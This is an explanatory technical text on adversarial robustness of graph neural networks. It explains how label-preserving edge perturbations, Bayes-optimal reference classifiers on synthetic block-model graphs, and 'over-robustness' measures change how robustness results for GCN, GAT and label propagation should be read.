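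People cannot judge whether a change alters a node's true class in a graph with thousands of nodes, so Gosch and colleagues generated their own graphs. If we know the process that generated a graph, we can calculate how probable each class is for a node, given everything visible in the graph. The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the most probable class, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. With two classes, if its answer changes after an attack, the old class would usually be wrong among graphs from that process that look like the changed one. A test that penalises a model for switching would therefore penalise the Bayes-optimal classifier too.

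### A graph with a known best answer

In a stochastic block model, the probability of an edge between two nodes depends only on their classes. The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) adds node features that also depend on class. It is a common test bed for GNNs, used recently in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025).

Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes, each with an equal chance of being in class 0 or class 1. They linked two nodes of the same class with probability $p = 0.63\%$ and two nodes of different classes with probability $q = 0.15\%$. They chose these values to match Cora, where a paper has on average 3.16 neighbours in its own class and 0.74 in others.

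Each node also has 21 features, drawn from a normal distribution centred on $\mu$ for class 1 and $-\mu$ for class 0. The feature separation $K$ is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. At $K = 0.1$ the features are almost useless for predicting a node's class, while at $K = 5$ they are nearly always enough to identify it.

The target is a new node that joins after training, and the classes of all the other nodes are known. Since both classes are equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of class 1 over class 0 as

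$$\frac{2\,\mu\cdot X_v}{\sigma^2} + (n_1 - n_0)\log\frac{p}{q} + (m_1 - m_0)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $X_v$ is the target's row of features and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The target has $n_1$ neighbours in class 1 and $n_0$ in class 0, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of nodes in those classes that it is not linked to. The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum, so each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

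Each neighbour counts $\log(0.63/0.15) \approx 1.44$ towards its own class. A missing edge to a node counts only about 0.005 against that node's class. Because the two classes are about the same size, the contributions from missing edges nearly cancel out.

For a node in class 1, the average of $\mu \cdot X_v$ is the squared length of $\mu$. Each centre lies half the separation from the origin, so this average is $K^2\sigma^2/4$. The features contribute $K^2/2$ on average towards the node's own class, with a standard deviation of $K$ between nodes.

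### A node with three neighbours

A node with three neighbours, all in its own class, and average features at $K = 1$ has log-odds of 4.82 for its class. Its features contribute 0.5 and its neighbours contribute $3 \times 1.44 = 4.32$. The table shows what happens as an attacker links the node to nodes of the other class.

| Edges added | Log-odds of the original class | Probability of the original class |
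|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.82 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 2 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | −0.94 | 28% |

After three edges are added, the neighbours' effects cancel out and the node's features determine its class, which stays the same. The fourth edge changes the class, so a model is wrong to change its prediction after the third edge but right to change it after the fourth.

Removing an edge to a same-class node has the same effect as adding one to a node of the other class, because either change moves the log-odds by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues proved that no other edge changes would alter the Bayes-optimal answer faster. The attacker's choice of which other-class node to connect does not affect that answer, because the formula counts every neighbour equally. The choice can greatly affect a GNN's prediction, however. For instance, a GCN gives more weight to a neighbour with few links.

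Most nodes do not have exactly average features. The normal distribution of the feature evidence implies that about 31% of nodes with three same-class neighbours would change class after three or fewer added edges, about 52% would need exactly four, and 17% would need more. A budget of three edges is therefore label-preserving for only some of these nodes.

### How many nodes can change class

Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs for each value of $K$ and drew 1,000 new nodes to attack for each graph. They linked each new node to a given number of nodes in the other class and checked whether the Bayes-optimal answer changed. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose answer changed. The second and third columns give the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy before any attack, first from features alone and then from features and edges.

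| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, with edges | 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 89.7 | 14.3 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 93.1 | 6.8 | 38.2 | 49.1 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
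| 4 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At $K = 1$, adding one edge is enough to change the true class of 9.1% of nodes, and adding three is enough for 46.8%. A typical node in these graphs has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other. If its features are average, it changes class at the third added edge, when its neighbours in the other class outnumber those in its own.

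The last column is the budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack. Even if all of a node's neighbours share its class, these additions put the other class two neighbours ahead, which is worth 2.88. At $K = 1$, fewer than 1% of nodes have features strong enough to outweigh that. The other class's lead is even larger for nodes that already had neighbours in it.

The percentages fall as $K$ rises because it takes more neighbours to outweigh the features. On average, the features count as much as about a third of a neighbour at $K = 1$, three neighbours at $K = 3$, and nearly nine at $K = 5$. An attack with the same edge budget can therefore change almost none of the labels in one network and almost all of them in another, depending on how much the features reveal.

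These figures come from linking every target to nodes of the other class, but actual attacks gave similar results when they spent their whole budget. Gosch and colleagues made sure they spent it by attacking a network that ignores edges, which edge changes can never fool. With a budget of the node's degree plus two edge changes at $K = 1$, the true class changed for 90.1% of nodes under Nettack and 99.2% under DICE. At $K = 0.1$, Nettack changed the class of only 63.9%. It chooses edges with a simplified GNN that was not very accurate on such graphs, and it sometimes made changes that strengthened the original class.

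We cannot work out from the percentages how many successful attacks in the literature involved no real error by the model. A GNN may misclassify a node after the first edge change, while the true class is still the same, and the later changes then only make the attack larger than necessary. In Ngo and colleagues' experiments on Cora, Nettack misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets with a single edge. In the synthetic graphs, one edge changed the true class of at most 14.3% of nodes. If Cora is similar, at least half of those one-edge successes were probably real errors by the model. When the attack can make as many changes as the node's degree plus two, the same comparison does not support this conclusion unless the features are very informative.

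### Statistics that stay the same while classes change

Limits on the degree distribution or on assortativity do not solve this problem. The degree test ignores classes, and Gosch and colleagues show how to exploit this. If one edge joins nodes $a$ and $b$, both in class 0, and another joins $c$ and $d$, both in class 1, an attacker can replace them with edges $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. Every node keeps its degree, but both new edges join nodes of different classes.

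Each of the four nodes has lost a neighbour in its own class and gained one in the other, so its log-odds fall by 2.88. For the node with three neighbours, two such swaps are enough:

| Swaps | Its degree | Same-class neighbours | Log-odds of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.94 |

The swap takes four edge changes at the node itself, the same number as the additions, and eight in the whole graph. By repeating it across the graph, an attacker could turn a network where most links join nodes of the same class into one where most join nodes of different classes.

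An attacker can also keep assortativity constant by choosing two edges whose ends match in degree, so that $a$ has as many neighbours as $c$, and $b$ as many as $d$. Both before and after the swap, the two edges each join a node of the first degree to one of the second. The share of edges between each pair of degrees therefore stays the same, as does the assortativity coefficient, which gives a DAC of 0. Suitable pairs are easy to find because most nodes have only a few neighbours. For example, the attacker can use any two edges that each join a node of degree 2 to one of degree 3, provided that each edge joins nodes of the same class and that this class differs between the two edges.

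DAC can be above zero when no classes change, as well as zero when they do. If all four nodes are in the same class but their degrees do not match, a swap can change assortativity while leaving each node with as many same-class neighbours as before.

Node-centric homophily, which compares a node's features with its neighbours', is harder to keep exactly constant. But an attacker can connect the target to nodes of the other class with similar features. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that a large enough graph will contain several such nodes, and that a target with few neighbours needs only a few of them to change class.

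On synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law, turning Nettack's degree constraint on or off made almost no difference to how much of the models' measured robustness came from keeping the same prediction after the true class had changed. The constraint therefore does little to keep an attack label-preserving.

### Real graphs are not block models

All these percentages depend on the CSBM, which differs from real networks. It does not produce a power-law degree distribution, it has only two classes here, and its edges are independent given the classes. But in a citation network, papers by the same group often cite one another. Three neighbours that all cite each other may provide less evidence about a paper's topic than three unrelated ones, so adding 1.44 for each could overstate the evidence.

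The degree distribution is probably the smallest of these problems. Most nodes in both the synthetic graphs and Cora have two to five neighbours, though low degrees are even more common in Cora. Gosch and colleagues built a second model in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, which gives a power-law degree distribution. They proved that the best way to change a node's class in this model is still to add links to the other class or remove links within its own.

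Another simplification is that every neighbour's class is known. In the usual test on Cora, the model is given only 20 labels per class. Duranthon and Zdeborová (2023), in *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, studied the CSBM with some labels hidden, where the classes of the unlabelled nodes depend on one another, so a simple sum is no longer enough. They derived an algorithm that passes estimates back and forth along the edges, and they conjecture that it is optimal. A reference classifier therefore seems available for this setting too, but only for synthetic graphs.

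Hidden labels can make it easier to change the true class. If we are only 90% sure of a neighbour's class, that neighbour counts for

$$\log\frac{0.9 \times 0.63 + 0.1 \times 0.15}{0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 0.63} \approx 1.08$$

instead of 1.44. Suppose the node in our example has three such neighbours, and the attacker links it to nodes whose labels are known. Its log-odds start at about 3.7, and the third edge already takes them below zero.

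Nobody knows the process that generated a real network, so nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal answer. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that different processes, with different true groupings, can produce exactly the same network, so the links alone cannot identify the true grouping.

One example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions. Researchers usually treat the factions as the members' true classes. Under the ordinary stochastic block model, however, a division into leaders and followers fits better, while a version that allows for differences in degree matches the factions more closely. Two reasonable reference classifiers could therefore disagree about a member's class before anyone has changed an edge, and also about which changes would alter it.

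Peel and colleagues studied methods that find groups from links alone. Node classification also uses features and some known labels, which rule out many of the alternative groupings. But features and labels don't determine how much weight one more link should have, and the number of edges needed to change a node's class depends on that weight.

The figure of 46.8% therefore does not carry over to Cora or any other real network. But in real networks too, a few changes can probably reverse the evidence about a node's class if links are strong evidence of class and the node has only a few of them. Links do seem to be informative about class on Cora. In Chen and colleagues' tests without an attack, the best defended GNN was 24 percentage points more accurate than a model that ignored links, which is about the same as the gap at $K = 1$ in the synthetic graphs. The comparison is rough, because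 Cora has seven classes and a different kind of feature.

### Two readings of "true class"

A more basic objection is that a forged citation does not change what a paper is about. On this reading, changing a node's edges cannot change its true class. Gosch and colleagues instead define the true class as whatever the data indicate after the change.

The same ambiguity exists outside graphs. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups definitions of an adversarial example by what each compares the model's new prediction with.

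| Definition | An attack succeeds if the new prediction differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's earlier prediction |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of the original input |
| Error region | the correct label of the changed input |

The corrupted-instance definition fits the fixed-fact reading because the aim is to recover the original label from damaged data. The error-region definition allows the correct label to change. If an original photograph and its altered version look the same to people, they have the same correct label, and all three definitions agree as long as the model classified the original correctly.

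When small changes can alter the correct label, the definitions can give very different results. Suppose the correct label is "yes" if two particular features are present, but a model has learned to require 20. With random inputs, an attacker needs to alter about ten features on average to change the model's prediction. Bounds from Diochnos and colleagues show that altering three or fewer is enough on average to produce an input that the model gets wrong. The model looks robust when only changes in its prediction are counted, because it ignores changes that should matter. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition and points out that researchers usually have no labels for changed inputs. They also have none for attacked versions of Cora.

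Much of the theory of block models treats a node's true class as a fixed fact that changes to the edges don't alter. In *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025) let an adversary rewrite all the edges of a small share of nodes, as fake accounts might do in a social network. The task is still to recover the groups that generated the original graph. *Robust recovery for stochastic block models* (2021) sets the same task when an adversary has changed a share of all the edges. It proves that if an algorithm can do better than guessing on the clean graph, it can also do so after a small enough share of the edges has changed.

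These guarantees cover the graph as a whole, not the particular nodes an attacker picks. Ding and colleagues' limit on the error rises with the share of rewritten nodes. A node with no edges still belongs to a group, but they note that nobody can infer which one, even without an attack.

In the CSBM, a coin toss decides each node's class before the node has any features or edges, so an attacker who adds edges later does not change that class. When Gosch and colleagues report that a node's class has changed, they mean that the other class has become more probable. Even on a clean graph at $K = 1$, the most probable class differs from the class chosen by the coin toss for 8.3% of nodes.

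"More probable" also assumes that every edge came from the CSBM, but the attacker's edges did not. Someone who suspects an attack should give unusual edges less weight. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) makes the general point that when an adversary is present, the best classifier may be quite different from the ordinary Bayes-optimal one.

In our example, the node has three neighbours in its original class and four in the other after four edges are added. Suppose an attacker picks some nodes at random and links each to four randomly chosen nodes of the other class. A clean node in this model rarely has seven neighbours split so evenly, but an attack on a node with three same-class neighbours always produces this split. We calculate that if the attacker has picked more than about 2% of nodes, the original class is again the more probable one. A model that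 kept its original prediction would then be right, but would be counted as wrong if judged against the reference classifier.

The two readings lead to different tests. If a node's true class is a fixed fact, every edge change preserves the label, and it makes sense to look for forged edges and discount them, as the detectors in the previous section do. But even the best classifier may fail once an attacker has replaced most of a node's evidence, so it would be unfair to expect a model to recover every label, and a test that allows many changes is a poor measure of how good the model is. If the true class is whatever the data now indicate, we treat the edges as genuine, and the model should change its answer when the balance of evidence changes.

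Whether new edges change a node's true class depends on what the label records and who made the edges. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to misuse it without being detected. The account's new links reflect what it now does, so a model that still classifies it as genuine is wrong. If fake accounts send links to a genuine user instead, the user is still genuine. Both cases could add the same edges to the graph, and the Bayes-optimal classifier for the CSBM would then classify the account the same way in both.

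Whether new citations change a paper's true class depends partly on what the label means. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a quantum computing paper in Citeseer labeled "Physics". After computer science papers began to cite it, a GCN changed its prediction to "Computer Science", which the study treats as a change in the true label. This is reasonable if the label shows which field uses the paper and the citations are real. If the label describes the paper's own content, the new citations are at most a hint that the original label was too narrow. The GCN's new prediction cannot settle which interpretation is right, because that prediction is what we are trying to check.

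## Robustness that persists after the true class has changed

In the synthetic graphs, the true class of a typical node with three neighbours in its own class changed when an attacker added a fourth link to the other class. A model is wrong if it switches after the second link or still gives the old class after the sixth, but an ordinary robustness test counts the second error as a success. Gosch and colleagues called it over-robustness in their 2023 study.

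### The opposite of an adversarial example

As before, let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the original graph and $G'$ the changed one. The changed graph is an over-robust example for $f$ at node $v$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $f(G)_v = g(G)_v$. The model gives the right class before the change.
2. $g(G')_v \neq g(G)_v$. The true class changes.
3. $f(G')_v = g(G)_v$. The model still gives the old class.

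An adversarial example also starts from a correct prediction, but the prediction then changes while the true class stays the same. No single changed graph can be both, but one node can have examples of each kind. A GCN might change its prediction for a node that gains two links to poorly connected nodes, yet keep it if the node instead gains six links to well-connected ones, to which the GCN gives less weight.

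A constant classifier, which puts every node in class 0, shows why a test for adversarial examples is not enough. Its prediction never changes, so it has no adversarial examples under any budget. But an attacker who changes the true class of a correctly classified node to class 1 always produces an over-robust example. In the synthetic graphs at $K = 1$, a budget of the node's degree plus two is enough to change the true class of nearly all the nodes the classifier gets right.

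A neural network that ignores edges is as unresponsive to edge changes as a constant classifier, but it can be accurate enough to use. At $K = 2$, such a network classified 83% of new nodes correctly.

### The same error in image classifiers

Suggala and colleagues used a reference classifier only to exclude perturbations that change the true label from the definition of an adversarial example. They did not consider models whose predictions stay the same when the true label changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this error in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, where people decided the true class. They called the altered images invariance adversarial examples.

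The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and then copied over parts of the difference. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled the results. For 55 of the 100 images in which the program had changed only a few pixels, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. One of the researchers also edited images by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this changed the digit people saw in 88% of them.

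Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a model whose designers had proved that it would give the recorded label for at least 87% of test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4. On 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the old label even for images that now show a different digit.

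When changing a few pixels in an image changed the digit people saw, an undefended network agreed with people's new label 80% of the time. Five models trained to resist small changes agreed only between 27% and 58% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing an ideal distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task. Such a measure would place every input of the same class closer to the original than any input of another class, so anyone who had it could classify every input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. The argument does not depend on the inputs being images, so we should not expect any simple count of edges to separate label-preserving changes from other changes.

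### Measuring over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues count how many edge changes a model withstands at each node before its prediction changes or the budget runs out. They divide this by the node's degree, because well-connected nodes withstand more changes, and average over the test nodes that have neighbours:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v \in V'} \frac{r_v(f)}{\deg(v)}$$

Here $V'$ is the set of test nodes and $r_v(f)$ is the number of changes the model withstands at node $v$. The version relative to the reference classifier, $R(f,g)$, uses the same formula but stops counting when the true class changes. The over-robust share is then

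$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

For example, two nodes in the synthetic graphs at $K = 1$ might both have average features. The first has three neighbours in its own class and one in the other, while the second has two neighbours, both in its own class. The third added edge changes the true class of either node. The attacker may add as many edges as a node has neighbours, so four at the first and two at the second. The model might withstand all four changes at the first node but only one at the second.

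| | Node with 4 neighbours | Node with 2 neighbours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the model withstands, divided by degree | 4/4 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | $R(f) = 0.75$ |
| The same, counted only while the true class is unchanged | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | $R(f,g) = 0.5$ |
| Changes the reference classifier withstands, divided by degree | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 | $R(g) = 0.75$ |

The over-robust share is $1 - 0.5/0.75$, or 33%. The model changes its prediction too late at one node and too early at the other. These errors cancel out in the ordinary measure of robustness, so the model scores 0.75, the same as the reference classifier.

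To measure the other error, Gosch and colleagues divide $R(f,g)$ by $R(g)$, which gives the share of achievable robustness that the model reaches. In the example, this is 67%. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of this share and $1 - R^{\text{over}}$. A model gets a perfect score only if it changes its predictions exactly when the true class changes.

An over-robust share of 33% means that a third of the model's measured robustness comes from changes that should have altered its prediction, not that a third of the nodes are over-robust.

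### How over-robust GNNs were in 2023

Gosch and colleagues measured this on the CSBM graphs from the previous section. They tested six GNNs, including GCN, GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour) and APPNP (which spreads predictions along the edges). The local budgets ranged from one edge to the node's degree plus two, and the main results use a budget equal to the degree.

An attack designed to fool a model is not the best way to find over-robustness, because it tends to change the prediction before the true class changes. The study therefore also used a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. In a CSBM, these links change the true class as quickly as any other links to that class, but a GNN is less likely to react to them.

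The table gives the over-robust share at $K = 0.5$ under this weak attack and two strong ones, Nettack and GR-BCD. GR-BCD follows the gradients of the model under attack, so its entries are missing for models that don't respond smoothly to edge weights. "LP" stands for label propagation, which uses the known labels of neighbours.

| Model | Weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
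| GAT | 29.2% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| APPNP | 30.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| GCN + LP | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| GAT + LP | 20.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| LP alone | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |
| Network that ignores edges | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |

Under the weak attack, nearly a third of the GCN's measured robustness was to changes made after the true class had changed. The network that ignores edges withstands every change, so its share of 35.6% is roughly the maximum for any model under this attack, and all the GNNs came close to it.

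The share falls as features become more informative. For the GCN under the weak attack, it was 25.7% at $K = 1$, 14.1% at $K = 2$ and 1.6% at $K = 4$. Much of this decline occurs because the budget more often runs out before the true class changes. When Gosch and colleagues instead kept adding edges until the prediction changed, they found extensive over-robustness in every GNN, though not in label propagation. Results with a limited budget were similar on synthetic graphs with a power-law degree distribution.

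At low $K$, some of the over-robustness probably arises because the models learned the task badly. At $K = 0.5$, the GCN classified only 71.5% of new nodes correctly before any attack, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Poor fit cannot explain all of the over-robustness, though, because at $K = 2$ the GCN classified 90.8% correctly, against an optimal 94.7%, and its over-robust share was still about half as large as at $K = 0.5$.

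### Label propagation as a remedy

The reference classifier in these experiments has access to the class of every neighbour. The GNNs were trained with the labels, but when they classify a new node, they receive only features and edges, so they have to infer a neighbour's class from its features and surroundings.

At $K = 0.5$, features alone identify a node's class only 59% of the time. Under the formula for uncertain labels in the previous section, a neighbour whose class we know with 59% confidence contributes about 0.22 to the log-odds, compared with 1.44 when we are certain of its class. The weak attack makes this worse by choosing nodes that look like they belong to the target's own class. A GNN may therefore treat the new links as further support for its original prediction.

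Label propagation spreads known labels along the edges. Let $Y$ be a table with one row per node and one column per class. A labelled node has a 1 in the column of its class and 0 elsewhere. Starting from $F^0 = Y$, the method repeats

$$F^{t} = \alpha D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} F^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)Y$$

where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees. In each round, a node adds up the scores of its neighbours, with less weight for links between well-connected nodes, and mixes the result with its own starting row. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. After the last round, each node receives the class with the highest score.

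Rows for unlabelled nodes normally start at zero, but Gosch and colleagues filled them with the GNN's predicted probabilities, so that label propagation adjusts the GNN's answer. They adapted this from *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which applied label propagation to the predictions of a simple model that doesn't use edges, mainly to improve accuracy.

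Suppose a GNN gives our node with three same-class neighbours a 90% probability of being in its original class, and this prediction does not change when links are added. We run one round with $\alpha = 0.7$, and every neighbour has a known label and four links.

| Links added to the other class | Score for the original class | Score for the other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.876 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.459 |
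| 4 | 0.667 | 0.559 |
| 5 | 0.641 | 0.649 |

The GNN alone would never change its prediction. With label propagation, the prediction changes at the fifth link, one link after the true class changes at $K = 1$. If the GNN were only 60% confident, the prediction would change at the same link as the true class. This fits the results in the earlier table, where label propagation reduced over-robustness without removing it.

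Adding label propagation to the GCN at $K = 0.5$ also raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%, so it worked there partly by making a poor classifier much better. At $K = 2$, accuracy hardly changed (90.8% to 91.5%), but the over-robust share fell from 14.1% to 10.3%. With very informative features, label propagation lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one percentage point.

Adding label propagation often made models harder to fool as well. Under Nettack, the network that ignores edges gave the best result for $K$ up to 3 when combined with label propagation. By the combined score, the best method was always that network, label propagation, or the two together, depending on $K$, and never a GNN.

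These benefits depend on having labels, on linked nodes tending to share a class, and on the kind of attack expected. Gosch and colleagues recommend label propagation against an attacker who takes over a genuine account. But if fake accounts link to a genuine user, a model that changes its predictions more readily when links are added will misclassify that user sooner.

### Whether over-robustness changes the ranking of models

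Researchers often use robustness tests to compare models. Correcting for over-robustness mostly did not change how the models ranked under strong attacks. With Nettack, only models with very similar scores changed places, and with GR-BCD the corrected and uncorrected results looked much the same. Strong attacks usually change a prediction while the true class is still the same, which leaves little over-robustness to correct.

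Weak attacks can give a misleading ranking of models by robustness. Under DICE, which here added random links to the other class, label propagation seemed the least robust method by a wide margin. After the correction, it was the most robust at $K = 0.1$ and $K = 0.5$. It had scored badly because its predictions changed at about the point where the true class changed, while the other models' predictions stayed the same beyond that point.

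SGA was only slightly weaker than Nettack, but the correction also changed the rankings obtained with it. Gosch and colleagues therefore advise using strong attacks, ideally ones designed for the model being tested.

This is reassuring for undefended models, but I think less so for good defences. An attack that is strong against a GCN may be weak against a model built to resist it, and such a model will often keep its prediction until the attack's budget runs out. The network that ignores edges is the extreme case, since even under Nettack, 19.2% of its measured robustness at $K = 2$ was over-robustness, compared with 0.8% for the GCN. Two defences that both withstand nearly every attack could therefore differ mainly in how much of their robustness is undesirable.

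### Robustness and accuracy need not conflict

If a test rewards a model for keeping its prediction after the true class has changed, a model can score better by becoming less accurate. Gosch and colleagues' proof that this conflict disappears for a newly added node concerns a classifier $f$ that minimises

$$L(f) + \lambda\,\big[\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f,g) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\big]$$

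$L(f)$ is the probability of misclassifying the new node. $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{over}}$ are the probabilities that a permitted change to the graph produces an adversarial example and an over-robust example, respectively. The weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are nonnegative.

The theorem assumes that all nodes in the training graph have labels, that the reference classifier $g$ is Bayes-optimal, and that the set of models we choose from contains a Bayes-optimal classifier. It also assumes that ties between classes have probability zero. Under these conditions, every classifier that minimises the whole expression is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weights.

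The main step of the proof compares the Bayes-optimal classifier with any $f$ that disagrees with it on graphs that occur with positive probability. On those graphs, $f$ picks the less probable class, so $L(f)$ is higher. The Bayes-optimal classifier agrees with $g$ before and after every change, so its $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{over}}$ are zero, and neither can be negative for $f$. The total is therefore higher for $f$, so $f$ cannot be the minimiser.

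The result follows almost directly from the definitions, because "robust" now means changing predictions when the Bayes-optimal classifier does. The accuracy term is still necessary, because a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples, even though it would be right only about 8% of the time at $K = 1$. Both definitions require the prediction to be correct before the graph is changed.

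The theorem does not show that training a GNN will produce such a classifier, or even that common GNNs can represent one. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023) give a partly encouraging answer on representation in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*. For large graphs whose nodes have few neighbours on average, they derived the classifier that is best by a criterion they call asymptotic local Bayes optimality, and a GNN can implement it. This classifier behaves like a network that ignores edges when they carry little information, and like a typical graph convolution when they carry a lot.

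But a model that can represent a good classifier will not necessarily learn it in training. At $K = 1$, the trained GCN was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. The theorem also covers only one new node at a time, so it does not apply to attacks on the training data.

A further problem is that nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for real networks. Suggala and colleagues point out that if the reference is only approximately optimal, the conflict returns. The accuracy term then pulls the model towards the Bayes-optimal classifier, the robustness term pulls it towards the reference, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

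### Indirect evidence from Cora-ML

Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness on real networks without a reference classifier, so they counted how many added links a GCN's predictions withstood. Their main example was Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers. They held out 40 papers per class for validation and another 40 per class for testing, and trained on the rest with all labels known. They then linked each correctly classified test paper to similar papers from one other class until the prediction changed, up to 128 links.

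On Cora-ML, the prediction for the median paper with one neighbour withstood more than ten changes, and most predictions withstood several times as many changes as the paper had neighbours. In the synthetic graphs, by contrast, a node's true class changed on average after no more changes than the node had neighbours, as long as $K$ was at most 3. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of predictions on Cora-ML are over-robust, and that attacks on the same model succeed because of the least robust quarter.

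However, withstanding ten changes is excessive only if the true class changes earlier, and nobody knows when it changes on Cora-ML. In the synthetic graphs at $K = 5$, a node with average features and one same-class neighbour changes class only at the tenth added link. If the words in Cora-ML were as informative as those features, withstanding about ten changes would be correct. They are probably less informative, because features alone identify the class 99.3% of the time at $K = 5$, while the model without links in Chen and colleagues' study reached only 61.8% on Cora. The comparison is rough, though, because that model may have had fewer labels to learn from.

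The number of links also depends on which wrong class is chosen. Gosch and colleagues repeated the procedure for each wrong class, and their plots of individual papers show the class that required the most links. An attacker would choose the class that required the fewest.

Label propagation alone generally changed its prediction after fewer than half as many links as the GCN, although its accuracy on Cora-ML was only slightly lower (84.0% against 87.1%). Adding it to the GCN greatly reduced the number of extremely robust predictions and left accuracy almost the same, at 86.7%. So the GCN did not need that much robustness to be accurate on clean data, though this does not show that its unchanged predictions were wrong.

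The pattern was stronger when only 20 papers per class had training labels. For the class that took the most links, papers with one neighbour then withstood more than 40 added links on average in all four citation networks tested. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, most predictions seemed to stay the same even after all 128 links were added.

### Later work

Measuring over-robustness does not appear to have become standard. Even some of the same researchers still define robustness as an unchanged prediction. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that guarantees a prediction will stay the same if an attacker changes up to a certain number of edges or labels in the training data. The method divides the edges into separate parts, trains a GNN on each and takes a majority vote. Each added or removed edge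 affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

With 50 parts, the guarantee can cover at most 25 edge changes. With more than about 50 parts on Cora-ML, each part has so few edges that the GNNs do no better than a network that ignores edges. The new method therefore adds predicted edges to each part to restore accuracy.

The guarantee is valuable if a node's true class is fixed and the attacker's edges are fake. If the true class depends on the edges, the guarantee can have the same flaw as the one for MNIST. In the synthetic graphs at $K = 1$, four added edges change the true class of two thirds of nodes. A guarantee that predictions stay the same under any four changes would therefore also guarantee over-robust examples at most of the nodes the model classifies correctly.

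Other work has avoided using a reference classifier by choosing tasks whose answers a program can calculate exactly. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023) asked GNNs to count small patterns such as triangles and recalculated the correct count after every edge change, so a model that kept its old answer when the count had changed was wrong.

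## Tasks where the correct answer after a change is known

For several graph tasks, such as counting triangles, a program can compute the correct answer after any change to the graph. For a few harder tasks, researchers can prove what the new answer is.

### Counting connected components

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) used a task of this kind in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, one of the first studies of attacks on GNNs. The model had to classify random graphs by whether they had one, two or three connected components, which are groups of nodes joined to one another by paths of edges. A program can compute the exact answer by starting at any node, visiting every node reachable from it, starting again at an unvisited node until none is left, and counting the starts.

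The attacker could make only changes that left the number of connected components the same, so the exact program served as the reference classifier. Limiting the number of changed edges would be a poor substitute, because even one removal can change the correct answer. In the toy citation network, all six papers form one component. Removing the link 3–4 leaves one component because paper 2 still connects papers 3 and 4, but removing the link 1–2 cuts off paper 1 and makes two components.

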